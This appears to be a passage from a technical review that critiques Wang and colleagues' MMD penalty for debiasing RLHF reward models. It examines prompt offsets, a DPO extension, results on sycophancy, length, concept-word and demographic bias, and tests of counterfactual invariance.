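As noted earlier, Wang and colleagues describe a penalty on the representation but print one on the score, and this mismatch runs through the whole paper. They first use f for any counterfactually invariant function of the text, then for the reward model's representation, and they write the penalty for a binary feature as an MMD between distributions of f. The full objective replaces f with the score r, and the next sentence refers to "discrepancies in reward predictions". Their appendix on demographic bias again describes the penalty in terms of the representation, but the formula that should follow is missing.

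The first author's dissertation, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (Wang, 2025), does not resolve this. It gives the same objective and settings, and it also omits the demographic formula and the kernel bandwidth. Both documents name public software for other stages of training (the OpenRLHF library for PPO and a script from the AlpacaFarm project for the first fine-tuning) but no repository for the penalty, so readers cannot check which version the experiments used.

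Counterfactual invariance is a property of the model's output, so the theory requires only the score to be independent of the bias feature. Penalising the representation removes more information. Suppose that long responses mostly answer requests for essays, and short ones mostly answer factual questions. A representation with the same distribution in every length bin could not distinguish an essay from a one-line fact, because the distinction would reveal the bin. The reward model needs this distinction to score how well an answer suits its prompt. A penalty on the score requires only that long and short responses have the same distribution of scores.

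The two penalties also change different weights. The score is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·f. A penalty on r gives a gradient to both w and the layers that compute f, so training can reduce the penalty by turning w away from the direction in which f varies with length. A penalty on f gives w no gradient, so training has to change the layers below to remove the length information from f.

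Matching the representation has an advantage over penalising only the score if a developer later fits a second output layer to the same features, for example to score safety. When only the score is penalised, the model still contains the bias feature, and the new layer can pick it up. This does not matter for a reward model with a single output.

### Prompt offsets

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, while the MMD penalty compares scores across prompts. If the reward model adds an offset c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, the offset cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. It doesn't change the best policy either, because it multiplies the weight of every response to x by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β). The offset therefore affects only the penalty.

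The size of this effect follows from a short calculation, which is an illustration and not a published finding. Take the sycophancy data, where exactly one response in each pair opens with "Yes, you are right." Suppose the reward model gives that response a bonus of g and adds a normally distributed offset with standard deviation s to each prompt. Scores without the phrase then have mean 0 and scores with it have mean g, both with standard deviation s. The difference between two independent scores, one from each group, is normal with mean g and variance 2s². The average of a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h over this difference is

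h/√(h² + 2s²) × exp(−g²/(2(h² + 2s²))).

Setting g = 0 gives the average within a group. Adding the two within-group averages and subtracting twice the between-group average gives

MMD² = 2h/√(h² + 2s²) × (1 − exp(−g²/(2(h² + 2s²)))),

which is the formula used earlier to compare bandwidths, with a standard deviation of s instead of 1. It is the one-dimensional case of a result by Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues. The table uses h = 1. Its last column gives the λ that would reduce the bonus to 0.1, from the 1.39 that the preference labels support, if the offsets stayed fixed and the sum counted each pair of bins once.

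| Spread of offsets s | MMD² for a bonus of 1 | λ that cuts the bonus to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.787 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 114 |

The response with the phrase scores exactly 1 more than its partner in every row, so the preference loss and the policy's incentive don't change. The penalty still falls by 98% from the first row to the last. Widening the kernel recovers little of this, since even the best bandwidth for s = 3 raises MMD² only to 0.021. The penalty is also hard to detect in a batch. For two bins of 8.5 responses to different prompts, the unbiased estimate varies by about 0.107, nine times the value in the last row. The conditional penalty has the same weakness because it also pools scores from different prompts.

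Real offsets are smaller than 3, but they still reduce MMD² substantially. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports the share of variance in reward scores that lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a data set of rated responses, this share was 34% to 64% for six released reward models and about zero for the human ratings, so most of the offset does not reflect differences in quality that people saw. If scores vary within each prompt with a standard deviation of 1, these shares correspond to offsets with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.3. For a bonus of 1, offsets of this size reduce MMD² from 0.177 to between 0.116 and 0.057, a loss of one third to two thirds.

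Those models were trained without an MMD penalty, and adding one could make the offsets worse. When labellers favour the bias feature, reducing the bonus raises the Bradley–Terry loss, but changing the offsets does not affect it. Training may therefore lower the penalty by rearranging the offsets while keeping the bonus.

For example, suppose 40% of prompts have two long responses, 40% have two short ones, and 20% have one of each. A model that scores long responses 1 and short ones 0 has an MMD² of 0.787. Now suppose the model adds an offset to each prompt, so that responses score −0.125 on long-only prompts and +0.125 on short-only prompts. In mixed pairs, the long response scores +0.5 and the short one −0.5. Long and short responses then both have a mean score of zero, and MMD² falls to 0.0008. But on any given prompt, a long response still scores one point more than a short one, so a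 policy would still gain by writing long answers.

A reward model could learn such offsets because the wording of a prompt often indicates how long the answers will be. Whether gradient descent would find them is an open question. An experiment could test this by logging, alongside the penalty, how much higher on average the model scores the longer response in each pair than the shorter one.

### Removing the offsets from the penalty

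The most direct remedy is to centre the scores by subtracting each prompt's mean score before computing the kernel. Lamparth and colleagues do something similar for their measure of how much a reward relies on a feature. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores also changes that measure but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they define a centred version.

With two responses per prompt, the centred scores are plus and minus half the difference between the two original scores, so one can apply the penalty to that difference, as suggested earlier for prompts that affect both length and quality. In the phrase example, the difference is +1 when only the first response has the phrase and −1 when only the second has it, and MMD² is 1.729 regardless of the spread of the offsets. This is the marginal version if the two responses are in random order. Always subtracting the rejected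 score from the chosen score holds the label fixed, which gives the conditional version.

This discards every pair in which both responses fall in the same bin, which would be 80% of the pairs in the length example. When the bias feature belongs to the prompt, as with the concept words, no pairs remain.

Centring can make a reward model worse at choosing training data from many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses with human helpfulness ratings, kept the 30% that the reward model scored highest, and then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's mean score on twelve separately generated responses. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The human ratings in this data set, unlike those in HelpSteer2, differed between prompts,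 and the subtracted means reflected some of that difference. A developer who also uses the reward model to select data can centre the scores inside the penalty and leave the model's output unchanged. The output may then still depend on length across prompts, which would harm data selection but not the policy.

Another option is to fix the offsets with absolute ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with a loss term that pulls each prompt's mean score towards its mean human rating. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model selected better responses across prompts than one trained without that term, but was slightly less accurate within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%). The term would penalise any offset that hides a bonus, but the constraint may be loose in practice, because three of the six released models with large offsets were trained on ratings. Neither Modrzejewski and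 Radzikowski nor Wang and colleagues combine any of these remedies with an MMD penalty.

### The extension to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log N(x),

where N(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. As *BA-DPO* (2026) explains, this constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The first term can therefore stand in for the reward, and the loss depends only on the policy's probabilities.

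In an appendix, Wang and colleagues make this substitution in the preference loss and add the penalty

λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(p(π/π₀ | bin m), p(π/π₀ | bin m′)).

The penalty uses the ratio of probabilities, while the preference term uses its logarithm. The ratio can be extremely large or small because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the policy raises the log-probability of each token by 0.1 on average, the ratio for a response of 200 tokens is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the policy lowers it by 0.1, the ratio is about two billionths. At any fixed bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel would give almost every pair of these ratios a similarity near 0 or near 1, and the gradient would nearly vanish. The logarithms in these examples are +20 and −20, which are much easier to work with, so an implementation should probably use logarithms.

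The logarithm causes a smaller problem when the bias feature is length. It is a sum over tokens, so it varies more for longer responses. If the changes per token are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 1 for 100 tokens and 2 for 400 tokens. With a bandwidth of 1, MMD² between the two groups is 0.094, although the policy favours neither length on average. The loss would penalise this difference in spread as well as any real preference for length.

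Dropping β log N(x) also shifts the implied reward by a different amount for each prompt, so prompt offsets return. Applying the penalty to differences in implied reward within each pair would avoid this as well.

Wang and colleagues report no experiment with the DPO version. The dissertation has two chapters of experiments on other variants of DPO, but Wang gives only the formula for this one. In discussing future work, Wang writes that applying the causal reward model to large, real-world data sets "remains a challenge".

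## Results on sycophancy, length, concept and demographic bias

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty in four experiments, on sycophancy, length, concept words and demographic terms. Each experiment starts from Llama-3 8B and compares a reward model trained on the Bradley–Terry loss alone with reward models that add the marginal or the conditional penalty. With one exception, the measurements come from policies trained with PPO on these reward models, not from the reward scores. A good result can therefore mean that the reward model improved, or only that PPO changed the policy less.

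### Sycophancy: counting a planted phrase

The prompts come from the test set in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), where the user suggests the correct answer, doubts it or suggests a wrong one. Wang and colleagues kept only the prompts with a correct suggestion. They split the phrase "Yes, you are right." 80/20 between chosen and rejected responses, as described earlier. Since this gave only 1,727 examples, they added conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, when fine-tuning the reference model.

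They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt, looked for the phrase, and averaged the results over three PPO runs. However, they describe the measure in two ways, first as whether the phrase appears "in any of those responses", and then as the percentage of prompts for which all 50 responses are sycophantic. The last two columns of the table give the share of all responses that could contain the phrase under each definition.

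| Reward model | Reported percentage of prompts | Responses with the phrase, if all 50 must have it | Responses with the phrase, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 92.7% to 99.9% | 1.9% to 92.7% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% | 62.6% to 99.3% | 1.3% to 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% | 19.8% to 98.4% | 0.4% to 19.8% |

The stricter definition is more plausible. The reference model learned from chosen responses, 80% of which open with the phrase. If it uses the phrase at that rate, nearly every prompt would produce it at least once in 50 responses. An ordinary reward model favours the phrase, so training a policy on it should not have lowered the figure to 92.67%. But under the stricter definition, the policy trained with the conditional penalty may still use the phrase in most of its answers.

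There is also no figure for the reference model, so it is hard to say what a perfect result would be. A reward model that neither rewards nor penalises the phrase gives the policy no reason to change how often it uses it. If the reference model used the phrase in 80% of its responses to every prompt, the chance that all 50 responses contain it would be about 0.001%, and 19.78% would mean that some of the bias survived. If the reference model's rate varies between prompts and is close to 100% on some of them, an unbiased reward model might produce 19.78%.

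The result favours the conditional penalty, which is the right one in theory when the phrase is added after the label. But the theory does not explain why the marginal penalty left so much of the phrase. In such data, a marginal penalty should make the reward model deduct points for the phrase, and the policy should then avoid it. A simpler explanation is that the marginal penalty was too weak. For a reward model that scores only the phrase, the conditional penalty counts the same discrepancy twice, once among chosen and once among rejected responses, so it is twice as strong at equal λ. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of λ but do not report which ones produced the published figures.

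The user is always right in this experiment, so it measures only the use of one phrase and not whether the policy agrees with falsehoods. A policy could drop the phrase and still accept every wrong suggestion. Sharma and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion, even a hesitant one, reduced the accuracy of AI assistants by up to 27%. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate how far a user's claim moves an answer from how firmly the model held that answer. They also found that base models rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. Prompts with a single user message cannot reveal this behaviour. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and warn that it is difficult to distinguish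 from related behaviour. This is a particular problem when the measured phrase is also a correct statement.

The planted bias is also much stronger than natural ones. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and found that a single feature, such as agreement with the user's beliefs, changes the probability that a response wins by at most about six percentage points. This is a log-odds difference of about 0.24, compared with 1.39 for a phrase that marks the chosen response 80% of the time. The larger difference is clear even in a small batch, but noise could easily hide the smaller one.

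### Length: win rate against response length

For length, Wang and colleagues used preference data from the AlpacaFarm project and planted nothing. They compared each trained policy with the reference model and computed

score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/N,

where N is the number of comparisons. They call this a win rate, but it exaggerates differences. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% gets a score of 70.

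Wang and colleagues compared 60 MMD-penalised runs with 56 baseline runs. The penalised runs covered a grid of penalty weights, bin counts and KL coefficients. The baseline runs used an ordinary reward model and subtracted a length penalty from its scores during PPO, with four KL coefficients, two learning rates and seven length penalties. Both MMD penalties gave higher scores than the baseline at similar average response lengths. This held for the smoothed curves of score against length and for the Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run beats on both score and brevity.

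They give these results only as plots, with no numbers or error bars. In Wang's dissertation, the axes run from about 50 to 175 for length and about 10 to 70 for score. The best policies therefore won about 20 percentage points more comparisons than they lost, and some runs did much worse than the reference model. The judge is not named. A judge that favours long answers would have only a limited effect on these results, since the curves compare policies at similar lengths.

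The length-penalty baseline may have been too weak. Its penalties range from 0 to 0.001, and if these are points per token, the strongest takes off only 0.1 points for 100 extra tokens. A reward model that adds a full point for those tokens would lose a tenth of that bonus. Whether a stronger length penalty would have closed the gap depends on the scale of the rewards, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

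The exception mentioned at the start is a test of the reward models themselves. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward and computed the average length at each rank. As λ increased, shorter responses moved up the ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but the same trend would continue if the reward model overcorrected and began to favour short answers. Overcorrection would be clearest at the strongest penalties, but their plot covers only λ from 0 to 3, although the sweep went up to 100.

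### Concept words: accuracy and bias in review classification

In the concept experiment, the chosen response is the correct sentiment label for the review in the prompt, and the rejected response is the wrong one. The data come from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to mark which reviews mention a concept. On restaurant reviews that people had also labelled, ChatGPT matched the human labels for "service" 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% agreement among the annotators.

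Each data set has three concepts: price, service and food for Yelp; music, acting and comedy for IMDB; and size, colour and style for Amazon shoe reviews. Zhou and colleagues planted a correlation between concept and sentiment by keeping, among the reviews that mention a concept, only those with the more common sentiment. In their Yelp data, every review that mentions food is therefore positive, and every review that mentions service is negative. Wang and colleagues write that they followed this procedure, but describe it the other way round, with every positive review mentioning the concept.

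Zhou and colleagues measure the bias as a difference between two accuracy gaps:

bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with the concept − accuracy on positive reviews without it) − (accuracy on negative reviews with the concept − accuracy on negative reviews without it).

A positive value means the model leans towards "positive" when the concept appears. The table shows the published results averaged over the three concepts in each data set, ignoring the sign of the bias.

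| Data | Reward model | Accuracy without the concept (%) | Accuracy with the concept (%) | Size of bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 69.0 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Marginal penalty | 97.2 | 97.7 | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional penalty | 98.1 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 74.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Marginal penalty | 87.9 | 88.0 | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional penalty | 60.6 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
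| Amazon | Ordinary | 59.5 | 67.0 | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Marginal penalty | 58.3 | 65.3 | 2.3 |
| Amazon | Conditional penalty | 84.2 | 82.4 | 1.8 |

The most impressive result is for price in Yelp, where the conditional penalty cut the bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71.47% to 99.04%. On IMDB, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy on reviews that mention music from 73.98% to 55.73%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88.35%. The conditional penalty's low bias on IMDB is weak evidence that it works, because a policy that answers "positive" to every review has zero bias, and 55.73% is not far above guessing. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and accuracy and leave it to future work.

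The accuracy of the ordinary policy is surprisingly low. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Llama-2 7B, on their biased data without any reward model. It reached 97.8% to 99.2% accuracy on Yelp and 95.7% to 97.5% on IMDB, with an average bias of 1.5 points on Yelp and 3.9 on IMDB. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their reference model similarly, so it was probably about as accurate. If so, PPO with the ordinary reward model lowered accuracy by some 20 to 30 points and created most of the bias. The penalised policies may then have done well on Yelp because PPO left them close to the reference model, as it would with a reward model that gave every answer the same score. Wang and colleagues do not report the reference model's accuracy, which would show whether this happened.

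The signs of the biases also do not match the planted correlations. Zhou and colleagues' procedure should produce a negative bias for service and size and a positive bias for the other seven concepts. With the ordinary reward model, the bias was also negative for style (−10.16) and acting (−20.94, the largest bias in the experiment). Wang and colleagues' description implies that all nine should be positive, but four are negative. Something other than the planted correlation must have caused part of the bias.

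One possible explanation is noise. The paper doesn't state the number of test reviews, but we can infer a minimum from the accuracies. On IMDB reviews that don't mention music, the three policies scored 77.78%, 68.89% and 88.89%, which requires at least 45 reviews. With 45 reviews, sampling error alone would give the ordinary policy's bias a standard error of about 12 points, nearly as large as its measured bias of 13.49. The actual number could be a larger multiple of 45. The accuracy gains on Yelp are too large to be noise at any plausible sample size.

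The marginal penalty reduced the bias for all nine concepts, although in theory it can miss a bias feature that is a property of the prompt. The penalty may have acted on the representation, as some passages in the paper suggest, or it may have weakened the reward signal so that PPO changed the policy less.

### Demographic terms: decisions about people

For demographic bias, Wang and colleagues used the 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF conversations that contain terms for age, gender or race. They trained on 90% of the examples and grouped the terms into 60 bins.

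The test, from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), has yes-or-no questions about a person on 70 topics, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, and "yes" is always the favourable answer. The explicit version states the person's age, gender and race, while the implicit version gives the age and a name that suggests gender and race. A regression estimates how much each attribute changes the log-odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man. A coefficient of 0 means no discrimination, and a coefficient of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

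| Policy | Gender, explicit | Race, explicit | Age, explicit | Gender, implicit | Race, implicit | Age, implicit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

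The average for the conditional penalty seems to contain an error. Wang and colleagues report 0.158 as the mean of its three implicit scores, but those scores average 0.168, which would raise the overall figure to 0.089.

The marginal penalty halved the average score, but the effect is small in absolute terms. Starting from a 50% chance of "yes", a coefficient of 0.121 changes the chance to 53.0% and one of 0.058 changes it to 51.4%. Some scores got worse. Both penalties raised the score for explicit age from 0.007 to 0.018, and the conditional penalty raised the score for implicit gender from 0.181 to 0.264. There are no error bars, so it is unclear which of these changes are real.

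More than nine tenths of the improvement under the marginal penalty comes from the implicit questions, which identify gender and race through names. The keyword lists that define the bins contain no names. The penalty could still have worked if the model represents names and demographic words in similar ways, but the experiment does not test this.

The averages are also hard to interpret. In Tamkin and colleagues' method, a negative score means discrimination against a group. Wang and colleagues report only positive values and treat lower as better, so they presumably took absolute values. They do not explain how they combined several race groups into one number. If they kept the original scaling, the age coefficient gives the effect of an age difference of about 26 years, while the gender and race coefficients compare whole groups, so an average over the three mixes different units.

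A policy can also lower its score by giving the same answer to every question. Tamkin and colleagues guarded against this by checking that decisions after an intervention still correlated with the original ones. When they added instructions to Claude 2's prompt, for example that discrimination is illegal, its average score fell to about 0.15 and the correlation was about 92%. Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o compare answers to 1,000 general HH-RLHF queries, and report that the penalty had little effect on the win rate. This suggests that the policy remained generally useful, but does not show whether it still distinguished strong loan applications from weak ones.

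### Why the better penalty differs between tasks

According to the causal theory, the right penalty depends on how the bias feature became associated with the label. The table compares the theory with the results and lists how many groups each penalty compares within a label.

| Experiment | Penalty favoured by the theory | Penalty with less measured bias | Groups within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
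| Sycophancy | Conditional, because the phrase was added after the label | Conditional | 2 |
| Concept words | Conditional, because the concept is in the prompt | Conditional, for eight of nine concepts | 2 |
| Length | Unclear, because labellers' taste and quality probably both matter | Neither clearly | 10 to 30 |
| Demographic terms | Marginal if the terms are mostly in the responses, conditional if they are mostly in the prompts | Marginal | 60 |

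Every row is consistent with the theory, but the last row is a weak test of it. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the demographic terms occur in prompts and in responses, so either result would have been consistent with the theory. The marginal penalty's lead in that row also depends on the implicit gender score alone. Without that score, the conditional penalty has a slightly lower average on the implicit questions (0.121 against 0.125).

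The number of groups explains the pattern just as well. The conditional penalty did better with two groups and worse with 60, where it has to compare 120 small groups of chosen or rejected responses. The batch size for this experiment is not stated, but a batch of 128 pairs would leave about two responses in each group. Small groups also hurt the conditional penalty in Makar and colleagues' earlier chest X-ray experiment, even though it was the right penalty in theory. Neither explanation accounts for the poor accuracy on IMDB. The larger λ is a more likely cause there, since the conditional penalty used 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two data sets.

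A variant of the sycophancy experiment, which Wang and colleagues did not run, could separate the two explanations. The phrase would appear at random in good and bad answers, and the labels would then be skewed towards answers that contain it. There would still be only two groups, but the theory would now predict that the marginal penalty works better. If the conditional penalty won again, its success in the original experiment would have little to do with the causal structure.

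### Limits common to the four experiments

All the results come from one small base model released in 2024. Fein and colleagues found length and sycophancy biases even in much stronger reward models, and the four experiments do not show whether an MMD penalty would help those models. Only the sycophancy results are averaged over repeated runs, which repeated PPO, apparently without retraining the reward model. For concept words, the published λ differs by data set and penalty, with no explanation of how it was chosen. If the choice used the test results, the reported gains are overstated.

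The two experiments with planted correlations gave the largest effects. The two with natural data, the kind a developer would have, gave either plots without numbers or changes of a few percentage points.

Each policy was also tested only for the bias its reward model had been trained to ignore. Lamparth and colleagues show that reducing a reward model's reliance on one feature can shift the pressure of policy training to correlated features, and that an audit on a fixed set of responses can miss the shift. For example, a policy that no longer gains from length might learn to use more bold type or more confident wording. Detecting this would require running the sycophancy, concept and demographic tests on the length-penalised policies as well.

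## What a small penalty value does and does not show

None of the four experiments tested counterfactual invariance directly, by scoring the same response with and without the bias feature. A penalty near zero shows only that the score is nearly independent of Z, and Wang and colleagues call independence "merely a necessary condition" for invariance.

### What equal distributions leave open

Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why independence is not enough. One is that independence can hold across groups of responses even when the scores of single responses are not invariant. Suppose lengthening every short answer in a data set changed scores of 0 to 1 and scores of 1 to 0. If the two scores were equally common, their distribution would stay the same although every score had changed.

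The other reason is that Z can affect the score without any visible association between the two, for example when the training data lack some values of Z. If no training response is longer than 500 tokens, the penalty does not limit the score of a 2,000-token response.

It can also happen when Z and the text share a cause that the analysis leaves out, such as the prompt. The prompt offsets described earlier are an example. If hard questions always get long answers and easy ones short answers, a deduction for hard questions can offset a bonus for length and keep both penalties small.

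Veitch and colleagues consider this gap a fundamental limit of observational data. They see the independence condition as the closest substitute for invariance that such data allow.

### Two scores with a zero penalty

Suppose responses are good (q = 1) or bad (q = −1) and short (Z = 0) or long (Z = 1), with all four combinations equally common. Each pair has one good and one bad response, and labellers always choose the good one.

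In the reversal example, the score is q for short responses and −q for long ones. Half of the scores in each group are 1 and half are −1, so the marginal MMD is zero, yet the model ranks long responses backwards. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the same case from two random bits. The exclusive-or of the bits carries no information about either bit alone, but together with one bit it determines the other.

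The conditional penalty detects the reversal. All chosen short responses score 1 and all chosen long responses score −1, so with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the MMD² between short and long responses is 2 − 2 × 0.1353 = 1.729 among the chosen responses, and it is the same among the rejected ones. The preference loss is also higher with this score, averaging 0.91 compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score.

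The tone example adds a trait u that is unrelated to quality q and length, with u = 1 for confident wording and u = −1 for cautious wording. The score is q + u for short responses and q − u for long ones. Among both short and long responses, a quarter of the scores are −2, half are 0 and a quarter are 2, so the marginal penalty is zero. The conditional penalty is also zero, because at either length good responses score 0 or 2 equally often and bad ones score −2 or 0 equally often. But changing only the length of a response moves its score by 2 points, as much as changing only its quality from bad to good.

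When labellers judge quality alone, the preference loss discourages the model from using tone. But suppose they like a confident tone in short answers and dislike it in long ones, so that their choices follow the score q ± u. The loss then favours this score. Both penalties are still zero, because the score has the same distribution for short and long answers and length affects the label only through the score. An MMD penalty can remove a general preference for long answers, but not a preference for another trait that reverses with length.

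### How little independence guarantees

Fawkes and Evans show that cases like the tone example are not rare. They start with the simplest case, where the score and Z each take two values. For a reward model with length as Z, every response then belongs to one of four types: it always scores 0, always scores 1, scores 1 only if it is long, or scores 1 only if it is short. Each response appears in the data at only one length, so we can observe only the share of 1s among short responses and among long ones. If length is unrelated to type, these shares are equal whenever the last two types are equally common.

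Suppose half of the scores are 1 in both groups. The three mixtures in the table would produce identical data.

| Always 0 | Always 1 | 1 only if long | 1 only if short | Responses whose score ignores length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

When most responses have the same score, fewer scores can change with length. If 90% of the scores are 0 in both groups, at least 80% of responses must keep their score when their length changes. This limit exists only because the score 1 is rare. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions, however large, can by itself limit the share of responses whose score changes. They also prove that among discrete causal models that satisfy the conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost never be invariant.

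Training does not draw models at random, and in the stress tests of Veitch and colleagues, the penalty that matched the causal structure did make classifiers less sensitive to edits. The theorem still means that evidence for invariance has to come from testing models on such edits rather than from the penalty value.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only a constant function is invariant. The result describes generic models, in which changing Z can turn any text into any other, so it does not rule out every useful reward model that reads the whole text. Adding a fixed phrase, for example, turns each text into exactly one other text, so a score that depends on the rest of the text is invariant without being constant. The result is more worrying for length,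 because a longer version of an answer can differ from the original in almost any way.

They also show that independence is equivalent to a weaker, distributional form of invariance if the comparison holds fixed a valid adjustment set. Changing Z for a whole group of responses would then leave the distribution of their scores unchanged, even if individual scores moved. A zero penalty on such a comparison therefore rules out a general bonus for the bias feature, provided the analysis has not missed a common cause.

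### A permutation test on new responses

Training minimises the penalty on its own batches, so a developer should first check whether the distributions also match on responses the model has not seen. The developer can score a held-out set, group the scores by Z, and run the permutation test described earlier. If the model was trained with the conditional penalty, the developer should run the test separately on chosen and rejected responses.

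A rejection shows that some dependence on Z remains, though in a very large sample it may be too small to affect the policy. Failing to reject shows little, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a difference that matters. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, long answers score 0.2 higher on average than short ones, and the held-out set has 100 long and 100 short answers. A t-test, the most sensitive standard test for such a shift, would miss the difference 71% of the time, and the kernel test does no better. Yet if β, the weight of the KL term in policy training, is 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a long answer by e² = 7.4. If the reference model wrote long answers 10% of the time, the best policy would then write them 45% of the time.

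### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test swaps the hypotheses, so its null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least θ, a margin the developer sets. Rejecting this null hypothesis supports the claim that the MMD is smaller than θ. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops two such tests for comparing samples.

Their bootstrap test uses the triangle inequality. The true MMD between the two groups is at most the MMD between the samples plus the distance from each sample to the distribution it came from. To estimate how large these two distances might be, the test resamples the data. It draws n points with replacement from a sample of n, counts how often each point xᵢ appears (Wᵢ), and computes

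D² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ − 1)(Wⱼ − 1) k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The test does the same for the other sample and adds the two values of D. After many repetitions, it takes the 95th percentile of these sums and adds it to the biased estimate of the MMD between the samples. If the total is below θ, the groups count as equivalent at the 5% level.

The other test treats the estimate of MMD² as normally distributed. It has more power, but the approximation becomes inaccurate when θ is small, and the test then gives a result of equivalence too often. Liu and Gandy found this when they compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s. The bootstrap test controlled its error rate on the same images.

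The main difficulty is choosing the margin θ. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test would succeed with a chosen probability, such as 80%, if the distributions were identical. For normal scores with standard deviation 1 and a bandwidth of 1, this margin is roughly 3.35/√n, where n is the number of responses per group. With 100 responses per group it is about 0.33, which is the MMD between groups whose means are 0.8 standard deviations apart, so the test could succeed even if the model had a large length bias. Ruling out a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,500 responses per group. With 10 length bins, the test has to succeed for all 45 pairs of bins.

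A margin chosen in this way reflects the sample size rather than the harm a bias would do. It seems better to start with the largest score gap that would be harmless at the planned β and collect enough responses to test for it. Even then, the test compares only distributions, so the tone example, which has an MMD of exactly zero, would pass at any margin with enough data.

### Training a fresh classifier to recover Z

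If the penalty acts on the representation, a developer can freeze the reward model and train a new classifier, or probe, to predict Z from its features. If the probe does better than chance on held-out responses, the features still contain information about Z. Some of that information usually remains after attempts to remove it.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) provides the closest test of what an MMD penalty leaves behind. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a projection of fixed text embeddings to minimise the MMD between groups, using five Gaussian kernels, and then trained new neural networks to recover the group. On word vectors labelled by gender, the networks' accuracy was 100% before the projection and 57.3% after it, where chance is 50%. Removing the difference between the group means before applying the MMD method reduced accuracy to 51.8%. An MMD of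 exactly zero would imply equal means, but training reaches only a small value, so part of a strong linear signal can remain. They used batches of at least 8,192 word vectors, so a reward model trained with a few responses per bin would probably retain more of the bias signal.

The result also depends on the type of probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that nonlinear classifiers can still recover information that existing erasure methods were supposed to remove. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares three nonlinear probes on the same erased features. On one set of tweets, where always guessing the more common class is right 50.1% of the time, a neural network recovered the erased concept 52.9% of the time and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. On another set, the neural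 network did better than the nearest-neighbour classifier, at 64.1% against 62.4%. Chance performance by a single probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

The data used for the probe matter just as much. He and colleagues studied LEACE, which removes a concept by making the group means equal. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE performs at chance by construction, so the result doesn't show how a probe would perform on new data.

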